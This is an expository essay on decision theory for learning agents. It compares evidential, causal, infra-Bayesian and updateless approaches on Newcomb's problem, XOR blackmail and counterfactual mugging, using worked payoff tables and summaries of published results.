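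With many rounds, the agent could also use either its next action or its whole plan for the remaining rounds as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find that both are natural extensions of evidential decision theory, while causal decision theory has only one such extension. The choice could matter if a predictor inspects the agent's program once, before the first round, because a plan to one-box every time may then be stronger evidence of a full box than one-boxing in the next round.

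### Why every action needs a positive probability

The probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of one-boxing. If the agent is certain that it will two-box, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability. They accept that this differs from the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic in their framework.

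*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how hard it can be for an agent that knows its own behaviour to reason about alternatives. The agent in its example can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof favouring the $5. Suppose it proves the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0" and so takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is true, and the second half counts as true in logic because the agent does not take the $10. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, if it is provable that a proof of a sentence would make the sentence true, then the sentence itself is provable. An agent that searches long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5, and further thought will not correct the mistake.

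With a little uncertainty, the division is possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would mean that it had gone insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it never learns what the right path is like.

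An agent that explores by taking each action with some small probability can eventually learn what the actions lead to, provided it plays enough similar games and the truth is among its hypotheses. But it must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

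Some critics consider exploration a hack, because they think a good decision theory should not need an agent to act at random just to make its calculations possible. The complaint is reasonable for a single round, but in a repeated problem the agent also explores to learn.

### When exploratory rounds are different

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job who sometimes explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a one-off theft worth punishing. But stealing regularly would make her look untrustworthy, and she wouldn't get the job. Her exploratory thefts therefore give her misleading evidence about what would happen if she stole regularly.

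The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts the agent's ordinary choice and ignores its exploration. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds:

| Agent's ordinary choice | Ordinary rounds pay | Exploratory rounds pay |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 11 (two-boxing) |
| Two-boxing | 1 | 0 (one-boxing) |

In each row, two-boxing looks better by 1, as it does with a policy-reading predictor. The agent can see that one-boxing is the better practice only if it has followed each practice for a while and records its exploratory rounds separately.

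### An agent that knows when it is exploring

In 2018, a researcher who publishes as Nisan constructed an agent that can tell whether it is exploring and still estimates the payoffs its other actions would bring. The process starts with a hidden state drawn at random, with every state equally likely. With a small probability ε, the agent explores by taking a random action. Otherwise it takes the action it values most. The payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state.

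Before acting, the agent receives an observation that encodes the hidden state and whether the agent is exploring, but it does not know the whole code. It also has an accurate probability distribution over exploration, observations, actions and payoffs. This makes the definition circular, because the distribution describes an agent that consults it. Nisan gets around the circularity with *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about random programs, including programs that use the same oracle.

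The agent can infer from the distribution which observations mean that it is exploring. In an ordinary round, it therefore knows that it will take its preferred action, and the other actions have probability zero. To evaluate those actions, it has to guess which exploratory observations belong to the same hidden state.

For example, with two hidden states and two actions, left and right, there are six possible observations: two in ordinary rounds, two when chance forces the agent left, and two when chance forces it right. The agent knows which pair each observation belongs to, but not which hidden state it corresponds to. Nisan's agent considers every way of matching the observations in each pair to the hidden states. To predict the result of going right after an ordinary observation, it uses the forced-right observation that the matching assigns to the same state. It adopts the matching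 that gives the highest expected payoff across all rounds.

An agent that chooses the most promising matching may be too optimistic at first, but acting on the matching corrects the estimate. Once the agent regularly takes the action that the matching recommends, its estimate for that action comes almost entirely from ordinary rounds and so is close to the truth. The correct matching is always available, and its estimated payoff is nearly the best possible, so the agent cannot keep choosing a worse one.

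Nisan proved two kinds of result:

- *Accuracy.* If payoffs cannot exceed *U*, then in an ordinary round the agent's estimate for the action it takes is within 4*U*√ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − √ε. With one exploratory round in 10,000, that means an error below 4% of *U* with at least 99% probability. With one in 100, the bound allows an error of 40%.
- *Optimality.* In ordinary rounds, the agent earns as much as if it knew the hidden state and chose the best action for it. In exploratory rounds, it earns the average over all actions.

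The accuracy theorem does not cover the actions the agent rejects. The proof of optimality also treats the agent's estimate for its chosen action as equal to what it earns, though exploration can make the two differ slightly. It is safer to read the result as an approximation that improves as ε gets smaller.

The agent has an accurate distribution from the start, so the theorems show what it can do with good data but not how it would get them. The construction also excludes many predictors, including those that respond to the agent's probabilities or treat exploratory rounds differently. It can represent an accurate action-reading predictor because the payoff can depend on the action. Nisan notes that the framework cannot represent Troll Bridge, a problem that punishes exploration, and that the agent would fail there if someone extended the framework to include it. The agent also refuses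 to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying helps only in a course of events that did not happen.

### What the player believes about the predictor's data

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) separates the part of a player that estimates probabilities from the part that decides. The estimating part is uncertain what the deciding part will do, so it gives one-boxing a probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The player believes the predictor started with the same prior as she did and has all her data, and perhaps more. From these data, the predictor calculates the probability ω that she will one-box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

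The player does not know ω, but if she learned it, she would adopt it as her own estimate, since the predictor knows everything she knows. Her expected value of ω must therefore be *p*. The variance of ω under her beliefs, σ², is larger the more informative she thinks the predictor's extra data are about her choice.

For any given ω, she one-boxes with probability ω and the predictor independently fills the box with probability ω, so both happen with probability ω². The average of ω² is *p*² + σ². Dividing by *p* gives the probability of a full box given that she one-boxes, and a similar calculation covers two-boxing:

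full box given one-boxing: *p* + σ²/*p*

full box given two-boxing: *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)

The difference between them is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the transparent box holds *r* and the opaque box may hold *R*, she prefers one-boxing exactly when

*r*/*R* ≤ σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

With 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one, the right-hand side must be at least 0.1. The table shows examples for *p* = 0.5. Where ω has two possible values, the player considers them equally likely.

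| Possible values of ω | σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.64 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

In the first row, the predictor knows only the player's probability, like a policy-reading predictor facing a player who decides by tossing a coin. The last row matches a perfect action-reading predictor. Hoang's formula covers these two cases and all the cases between them. It also explains how two players with the same theory can disagree about Newcomb's problem, if one of them thinks nobody could know her choice better than she does.

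Hoang proves that extra data cannot reduce σ², so a better-informed predictor makes one-boxing look better or leaves it unchanged. If the player believes the predictor is almost certain of her choice, she prefers one-boxing for any *R* larger than *r*. This requires the predictor's remaining doubt to be small compared with her own, so if she is already 99% sure what she will do, the predictor must be considerably surer.

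In a repeated problem, the player could estimate the right-hand side of the condition without knowing anything about the predictor's data. If the box was full in 82 of 100 one-boxing rounds and 18 of 100 two-boxing rounds, the difference is 0.64, well above 0.1. This estimate assumes her choices and the predictor's information follow the same pattern in every round.

The result also depends on the predictor knowing everything the player knows. If the player instead has all the predictor's data, she prefers two-boxing as long as she thinks the random draw that fills the box is independent of her choice. Hoang doesn't settle the more realistic case where each knows things the other doesn't, though he expects the same general pattern.

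He also proves that no agent can guarantee a good choice by this standard in every problem. Suppose there are *n* boxes and the predictor has the same data as the player. It puts the prize in the first box that she thinks she has at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing. Whatever her probabilities are, she must then believe she will probably choose the wrong box, with a probability of at least 90% if there are ten boxes. The proof works because the reward depends on the player's own uncertainty about her choice, a dependence that many standard models of learning rule out.

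### When each learner chooses well

An agent that learns a causal graph chooses well if it considers a graph with an arrow to the forecast from whatever the predictor responds to, and if its experience lets it tell that graph from the others. If the predictor responds to the agent's action and is accurate, a few rounds of each action are enough to tell the graphs apart. If the predictor responds to the agent's policy, the arrow has to start at the policy, and the agent has to have tried different policies.

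An evidential learner chooses well if it has data on every action and the predictor responded to each action as it would if the agent took it regularly. Exploration provides this data when the forecast tracks each action. When the forecast tracks the policy, the agent has the same problem as the action-value learners that can settle only on ratifiable policies, and it too would have to compare long periods under different policies.

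## Third view: learn what can be guaranteed

A learner that builds a model of its environment can go badly wrong if every model it considers is false. Kosoy therefore doesn't require the models to be complete. Her agent looks for regularities that hold whatever else happens, works out the payoff each one lets it guarantee, and tries to earn at least that much. In 2019 she described this as reinforcement learning with incomplete models. She and others have since developed it into a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism.

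### Why an exact model of the predictor is out of reach

Suppose a predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent's program. An exact model of this predictor must then include the agent's program. If the agent ran this model while deciding, the model would run the agent, which would run the model again, and so on. Stopping this regress early doesn't help much, because one full run of the agent's program already takes all the time the agent has to decide.

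Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue more generally that if an environment takes more computation than the learning algorithm, no hypothesis that the algorithm can easily compute will describe the environment perfectly. They think an agent in the real world is always in this position, since the world contains the agent and can contain other, more complex agents. Kosoy told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that an agent reasoning about its own improvement has the same problem, because it cannot have a perfect model of itself.

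Some predictors are still easy to describe, such as one that copies the agent's last choice. Even a predictor with very complicated workings may determine the payoffs by a simple rule, such as "the box is full whenever the agent one-boxes". The difficulty arises when the agent's observations depend on parts of the predictor's behaviour that the agent cannot compute.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

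Diffractor and Kosoy give the example of a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could work out. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every bit, including the ones the agent doesn't understand. An incomplete hypothesis can consist only of the claim that every other bit is 0. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which every other bit is 0. The set must be convex, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. A convex set of distributions that includes its boundary is called a *credal set*.

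An incomplete hypothesis about the boxes might be that if the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability at least 0.6. It leaves open what happens if the agent two-boxes. If the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, one-boxing is worth between 6 and 10 on average, and two-boxing between 1 and 11. To reduce each range to a single average, the agent would need to assign a probability to every possibility the hypothesis allows. But that would make the hypothesis a complete description of the environment, with precise claims about things the agent knows nothing about.

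An infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest values instead. If *C* is the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows when the agent follows some policy, then

value of the policy = the minimum, over all μ in *C*, of the expected reward under μ.

Here one-boxing is worth 6 and two-boxing 1, so the agent one-boxes. Diffractor and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst environment in the set "Murphy", but the agent does not have to believe that anything is working against it. The agent is guaranteed at least the minimum payoff in every environment that fits the hypothesis, and it will usually earn more if the environment is not hostile.

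This pessimism applies only within a hypothesis. The agent normally has many hypotheses, and it should do well whichever of them is true. Several can be true at once, because each describes only part of the environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that if an algorithm has low regret on all its hypotheses, its average reward will therefore at least come close to the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. A vague hypothesis that guarantees almost nothing does no harm if a more informative one is also true.

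### XOR blackmail

Kosoy's main example in the comments under Finnveden's post is XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent would pay if it received a letter demanding $1,000. The letter claims that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if this claim is true.

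| Agent's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter, agent loses nothing | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

Paying has no effect on termites and only changes when the letters arrive, so refusing is the better policy by $990 a round. But once a letter has come, an evidential agent pays, because it reasons that paying would prove the house is sound and refusing would prove it has termites. A learner that keeps a separate average for rounds with letters would make the same mistake if the blackmailer foresaw even its experiments, because it would find that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1 million.

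In Kosoy's repeated version, the agent sees in each round whether a letter arrives, then pays or refuses, and then learns whether it has termites. Kosoy considers two incomplete hypotheses. Under the *termite hypothesis*, there is a 1% chance of termites in every round, whatever the agent does, but when letters arrive is left open. The agent can guarantee an average of −$10,000 by refusing but only −$11,000 by paying, since a letter might come every round.

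According to the *payment hypothesis*, the house never has termites when the agent pays. This also agrees with everything the agent will ever observe, because a letter reaches a paying agent only when its house is sound. But the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that a letter will come, or that the house is sound when none does. In the worst case, no letters arrive and termites come every time, so the agent can secure only −$1 million a round.

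An agent that learns successfully must therefore eventually average at least about −$10,000, because the termite hypothesis is true and guarantees that much. If the agent is disposed to pay in a fraction *f* of rounds, it averages −$10,000 − $990*f*, so *f* must shrink towards zero. The agent learns to refuse without rejecting the payment hypothesis or working out which events cause which.

Kosoy describes the termite hypothesis as giving the same probability of termites whether or not a letter has arrived. This is false for rounds in which a letter has come, since an agent that refuses gets letters only when it has termites. The argument works if the 1% is the probability of termites in a round before the agent knows whether a letter will come.

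The agent would not pay even if the payment hypothesis included the detail that letters arrive in 99% of rounds, as they do for an agent that pays. The hypothesis would then guarantee −$10,990, which is still too little. A hypothesis can guarantee more than a policy earns only if it is false, and if the agent acts on it for long enough, the guaranteed payoff fails to appear.

### A predictor with less computing power than the agent

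Demski asked how this approach would handle a predictor that thinks much more slowly than the agent. He worried that the agent might two-box, or might never settle on either action. It could keep switching because, while it two-boxed, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box, and while it one-boxed, to the hypothesis that its action has no influence on the forecast.

Kosoy sketched an answer in which the predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of every round, knows the rest of the agent's program and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent doesn't run any program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. Otherwise the forecast may be wrong, for instance because the predictor might simply expect two-boxing.

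With the usual payoffs, the agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and I one-box, the box will be full", which guarantees 10. It might also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its internal state. This hypothesis is much more detailed, but it does not predict what that state will be, so it guarantees only the 1 in the transparent box. Kosoy concludes that the agent will one-box, assuming it cannot exploit the predictor to get more than 10.

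The hypothesis that worried Demski also guarantees only 1 if it leaves open whether the box is full. If it adds that the box is always full, it guarantees 11, and a period of regular two-boxing will refute it. But Kosoy's sketch needs hypotheses in which running a program can affect the outside world. She considers such hypotheses realistic but says allowing them has a drawback.

### Building the forecast into the hypothesis

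Worst-case reasoning favours one-boxing only if the agent's hypothesis specifies that the forecast matches the agent's policy. Suppose the hypothesis instead allows two environments, one where the box is full and one where it is empty. One-boxing then guarantees 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1, so the agent two-boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

Diffractor and Kosoy do this with the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might have forecast. If the agent ever acts differently from the forecast in its environment, it enters "Nirvana" and gets a very high or infinite reward. An environment with a wrong forecast is then never the worst case, so the agent's guarantee comes from the environment where the forecast is right.

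Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent introduction to the theory, uses a version with contradictions in place of infinite rewards. It measures losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so the worst case is now the highest expected loss. Each round of a problem works as follows:

1. The state records the policy that the predictor has forecast and what the agent has observed so far. At the start, the forecast could be any policy.
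2. If the agent acts as forecast, the rules of the problem determine what it observes next.
3. If the agent departs from the forecast, the result is a contradiction, and the probability of that course of events disappears.
4. After the last step, a new round begins, and again the forecast could be any policy.

Because of step 3, the probabilities of all outcomes can add up to less than 1. The missing part represents the probability of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to the expected loss, so it has the same effect as the best possible outcome.

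In Newcomb's problem with Nozick's sums, receiving $1 million is a loss of 0 and receiving $1,000 is a loss of 1:

| Agent's policy | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000: loss 0 | Contradiction: 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Contradiction: 0 | $1,000: loss 1 | 1 |

One-boxing is optimal because it has the lower worst-case loss. The agent can't expect to take both boxes and find the opaque one full, because that would contradict the forecast. An evidential agent that is certain the predictor is right would also one-box.

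In XOR blackmail, part of the probability can disappear. Suppose the agent pays but the predictor has forecast refusal. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, no letter comes and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 a letter comes, the agent pays, and this part of the probability disappears, so the expected loss is 0. If the predictor has forecast payment, the expected loss is 0.01099, counting $1 million as 1. This is the worst case for an agent that pays. Refusing is again better, with a worst case of 0.01. These two worst cases are the averages of $10,990 and $10,000 from the earlier table.

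### Counterfactual mugging

The two theories differ in *counterfactual mugging*, where even an evidential agent that trusts the predictor does badly. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying averages $4,950 a round, compared with nothing for a policy of refusing. But once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $100, so an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses.

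To turn the payoffs into losses, count receiving $10,000 as 0 and losing $100 as 1. Receiving nothing is then a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. The expected losses are:

| Agent's policy | Payment forecast | Refusal forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | contradiction on heads, 0.5 × 0.99 on tails = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | contradiction on heads, 0.5 × 0 on tails = 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

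Paying has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent pays. Without the contradictions, the agent would have to allow for the predictor forecasting refusal even if it paid. Paying would then average −$50 in the worst case, while refusing would guarantee $0, so the agent would refuse.

In 2019, Kosoy thought that agents of this kind could not handle counterfactual mugging. She wrote that the assumption about the predictor "is not in the space of models at all", because it concerns what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She also found it unclear how any agent could learn such a fact from observation. She suggested letting the agent commit in advance to paying, so that it could see what happened on tails and check the assumption against experience.

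Demski objected that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world, and so permanently ruin its prospects. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. She was also not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

The later formalism removes her first obstacle because its states record a forecast policy, so the assumption can be expressed as a hypothesis. Repeating the problem partly answers her question about evidence. An agent that pays whenever the coin lands heads will receive $10,000 on every tails, as the hypothesis predicts. An agent that always refuses receives nothing on tails, which fits the hypothesis and a predictor that never gives anyone money equally well. So the agent has to try paying for a while, even though no single payment appears to achieve anything.

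### Updating without forgetting the other branch

The calculation for counterfactual mugging compares whole policies before the coin toss, but the agent must still want to pay after it has seen heads. An ordinary Bayesian update would discard the tails branch, which contains the only reason to pay.

Diffractor and Kosoy explain the problem with a simpler game. The agent sees a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment *Copy*, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In *Reverse Heads*, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. Saying "tails" on tails is clearly right, which leaves the question of what to say on heads. Calculated before the toss, the averages are:

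| Answer on heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the other branch, each answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

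The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of what each environment would have contributed on tails: 0.5 in *Copy* and 0.25 in *Reverse Heads*. With these amounts added, the agent gets the figures in the table again and says "tails". Aryal and colleagues implement this by storing every possibility as a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset *b*. The value of a reward function *f* is then

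λ × (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*.

When an observation rules out a branch, the update moves the expected reward of that branch into *b*.

In counterfactual mugging, the recorded loss from the tails branch is 0 if the predictor forecast payment and 0.495 if it forecast refusal. With these amounts included, the worst-case loss after heads is still 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent carries out its policy of paying.

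### From an optimal policy to an algorithm that learns it

The calculations for Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging show only that the right policy is optimal under the hypothesis. An agent could have the hypothesis and still follow another policy, for example because it gives more weight to a different hypothesis and never tests this one.

If an agent's hypotheses include the one for Newcomb's problem and its average regret on each of them shrinks towards zero, it must come to one-box in nearly all rounds. Otherwise it would keep getting less than the hypothesis guarantees. Gelb's series also includes a theorem that, as the discount factor approaches 1, a policy that is optimal under the hypothesis becomes optimal in the original problem too, provided the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. One version with transparent boxes fails this condition.

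All of this assumes that the agent has low regret, which no algorithm can achieve for some sets of hypotheses. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven (the lowest loss forever) and any other move leads to Hell (the highest loss forever). In the other, the outcomes are reversed. If the agent makes that first move with probability *q*, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − *q* in one environment and *q* in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, and the agent cannot undo its mistake. The post describes such traps as a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian learning theory.

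Appel and Kosoy prove that low-regret algorithms exist for several large classes of hypotheses. In their framework, the agent chooses an action in each round, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns a convex set of probability distributions over observations to each action. The environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Over *T* rounds, the regret for a hypothesis is

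*T* × (the highest average reward the hypothesis guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward),

calculated for the worst environment that the hypothesis allows.

Their algorithm has one part that makes predictions and another that chooses actions. The predicting part works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor makes money if its hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit reliably, because it would eventually own more than that total. The market's predictions must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis.

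A market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, it never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when rewards fall short of the predictions.

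The other part of the algorithm chooses probabilities for the actions. It looks for a choice that either earns nearly as much as the hypotheses guarantee or produces evidence that tells them apart. A quantity called the *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how much the agent can still lose to hypotheses that its data barely distinguish from its current predictions. Appel and Kosoy prove that

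regret ≤ 2*T* × *d*(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*).

Here *d* is a version of the coefficient, β limits the total error of the predictions, α limits their total excess optimism, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. For a finite list of *N* hypotheses, β is ln(2*N*/δ). With δ at 0.01, β is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so a long list adds little to the error. The limit on excess optimism grows only with √*T*.

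They extend the limits on prediction error to infinite classes that a finite number of hypotheses can approximate closely. Whether the regret is then small depends on *d*. They work it out for two families:

- *Robust linear bandits.* Each hypothesis is a point in a vector space and allows the distributions that satisfy certain linear equations. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows with √*T* and in proportion to the dimension of the space. An earlier bound by Kosoy grew with the square of the dimension.
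- *Episodic robust Markov decision processes.* These are Markov decision processes in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over what comes next. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps, regret grows at most as *H*√(*S*³*AT*), again apart from logarithmic factors and under a condition that limits the total reward in an episode. Since each episode starts afresh, a mistake in one cannot do permanent damage.

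When regret is proportional to √*T*, playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. But Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve a similar rate for robust Markov decision processes.

The termite hypothesis fits their framework if we treat an "action" as a policy for one round, either paying or refusing if a letter comes. The hypothesis then allows every distribution over letters and termites in which the chance of termites is 1%. With only two policies and visible payoffs, an agent can achieve low regret, so it can learn to refuse.

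The hypotheses with contradictions do not fit directly into Appel and Kosoy's framework, because its sets contain only full probability distributions. In simple cases, the agent can avoid this problem by again choosing a whole policy at the start of each round, provided the predictor reads that policy without error. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a choice between an option that averages $4,950 and one that averages $0, and a standard learning algorithm can find the better one. This amounts to the short-term commitment Kosoy suggested in 2019. It does not provide an algorithm for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time and represents the predictor through contradictions.

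### The 2026 Newcomb experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In every round of Newcomb's problem, the agent calculated each candidate policy's worst-case value, chose the policy with the highest one, and sampled an action from that policy.

Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent one-boxed above the threshold of 0.55 and two-boxed below it. They report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, including cases where the agent has to randomize.

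Since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, it had nothing to learn, and worst-case reasoning made little difference. Any program that calculated each policy's average reward from the same information would have made the same choices. The result confirms that the software selects the optimal policy under a correct hypothesis. An agent that had to discover the predictor's accuracy would also need several hypotheses about it and a way to update them from its payoffs. The agents in the same paper's bandit experiments learn unknown reward probabilities this way.

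## Fourth view: choose a policy before the evidence comes in

The infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it keeps a record of the branch in which the coin landed the other way. An *updateless* agent reaches the same answer more directly. It works out which policy looked best before it made any observations, then takes the action that policy gives for what it has seen. It pays in counterfactual mugging because paying on heads looked best before the toss, and it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing looked best before the predictor made its forecast. Theories of this kind are called *updateless decision theory*, or UDT.

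An updateless agent still uses evidence. In the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one reader describes two envelopes, one that contains $100 and one that costs $10,000 to open. A long computation reveals which is which. The best policy is to run the computation and open the envelope with the $100, or to open neither if there is no time. An updateless agent will follow this policy. In a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted. But the agent never revises the probabilities it used to compare policies.

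Demski agrees with Kosoy that learning belongs in decision theory. But in the exchange under Finnveden's post, he objected to why her agents one-box when the predictor learns from their past choices. If an agent one-boxes only to improve later forecasts, it loses that reason when it cares little about later rounds or knows there won't be any.

### What one-boxing earns in later rounds

Suppose the predictor remembers the last *m* rounds and expects one-boxing with a probability equal to the agent's one-boxing rate in those rounds. If the agent one-boxed in seven of the last ten, the opaque box is full with probability 0.7. One more one-boxing choice costs the agent 1 now. It also raises the probability of a full box by 1/*m* in each of the next *m* rounds, which is worth 10/*m* each time. With a discount factor of γ, one-boxing is better when

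(10/*m*) × (γ + γ² + … + γ^*m*) > 1.

For *m* = 10, the sum in brackets must be more than 1. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.999, so the threshold is just above that, at about 0.5002. A predictor that remembers only one round gives the threshold of 0.1 for copying the last choice. A longer memory spreads the same total return of 10 over more rounds, so the agent has to be more patient:

| Rounds remembered | One-boxing is better if γ is above | Final rounds in which two-boxing is better (γ = 1) |
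|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 100 |

The last column is for an agent that does not discount at all but knows when the game will end. With a memory of 100 rounds, each one-boxing choice returns 0.1 in every round that is left, so it no longer covers its cost when fewer than ten rounds remain. (At exactly ten, the agent is indifferent.)

Demski expected a known last round to prevent one-boxing in many earlier rounds too. With this predictor, it does so only in the rounds in the table, because the predictor, like the one that copies the last choice, doesn't look ahead to the end of the game.

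### Whether an impatient agent should two-box

Suppose the predictor remembers ten rounds and the agent's discount factor is 0.4. If the agent one-boxed, it would give up 1 now for later gains it values at only 0.67, so it always two-boxes. After ten rounds, it finds the opaque box empty every time. It earns 1 a round and can see that an agent with a record of one-boxing would be earning 10.

Demski thinks the agent's impatience is not the only problem here. The agent can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it, and he suggested that a proper definition of this regret would allow a learner to one-box. Kosoy replied that the agent should two-box because a one-boxer does worse by the agent's own measure, as the extra 1 comes early and the full boxes come late. She added that two-boxing in every round also beats one-boxing in some rounds and two-boxing in the rest.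 Her comparisons hold for this predictor, since each one-boxing choice loses the agent 0.33 whatever it does in the other rounds.

Demski also compared the agent to a hyperbolic discounter, whose preferences reverse as time passes. Such a person might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer the $100 once it is available today. The comparison is only partly right, because an agent with a constant discount factor plans to two-box next week and still wants to when next week comes. It would like to bind itself only if the predictor could see the commitment and respond by filling the next box. Kosoy said the agent would gladly make such a visible commitment, because it could then take both boxes now and still find the next one full.

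Demski accepted her answer for a predictor that starts with a random or fixed guess and improves only by watching the agent's choices, but not for one that can forecast well from the first round. Against the second kind, with a discount factor of 0.4, a constant one-boxer gets a discounted total of 16.7 and a constant two-boxer gets 1.7, so impatience gives the agent no reason to two-box. That predictor can also see when an agent is facing its last Newcomb problem and has nothing to gain from a good record. If the agent would two-box for that reason, the predictor leaves the box empty.

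### A predictor slower than the agent

Demski's main test case was *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program to learn its forecast. Once the agent knows whether the box is full, it can get 1 more by taking both boxes. But the predictor may know enough about the agent's program to foresee this reasoning without running all of it. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the powerful agent earns 1, while a simpler agent that always one-boxed would earn 10.

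In the version Demski had in mind, the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before the first round. The predictor is a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The statements can be about what a program will output, so the predictor can learn about the agent from similar programs before the agent makes its first choice.

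Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and right in the first round. A more powerful agent can work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent might have met many such predictors one after another, but then it would have learned from them that one-boxing fills the box, and ordinary learning would be enough.

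Demski's answer to the problem is for the agent to decide early. Suppose the agent thinks for an hour and the predictor can follow only the first minute. If the agent settles on one-boxing within that minute and sticks to it, the predictor can see the decision and fill the box. The agent can spend the other 59 minutes refining its probabilities, as long as it doesn't reconsider that choice. An agent that chooses only after it has calculated everything can't one-box predictably.

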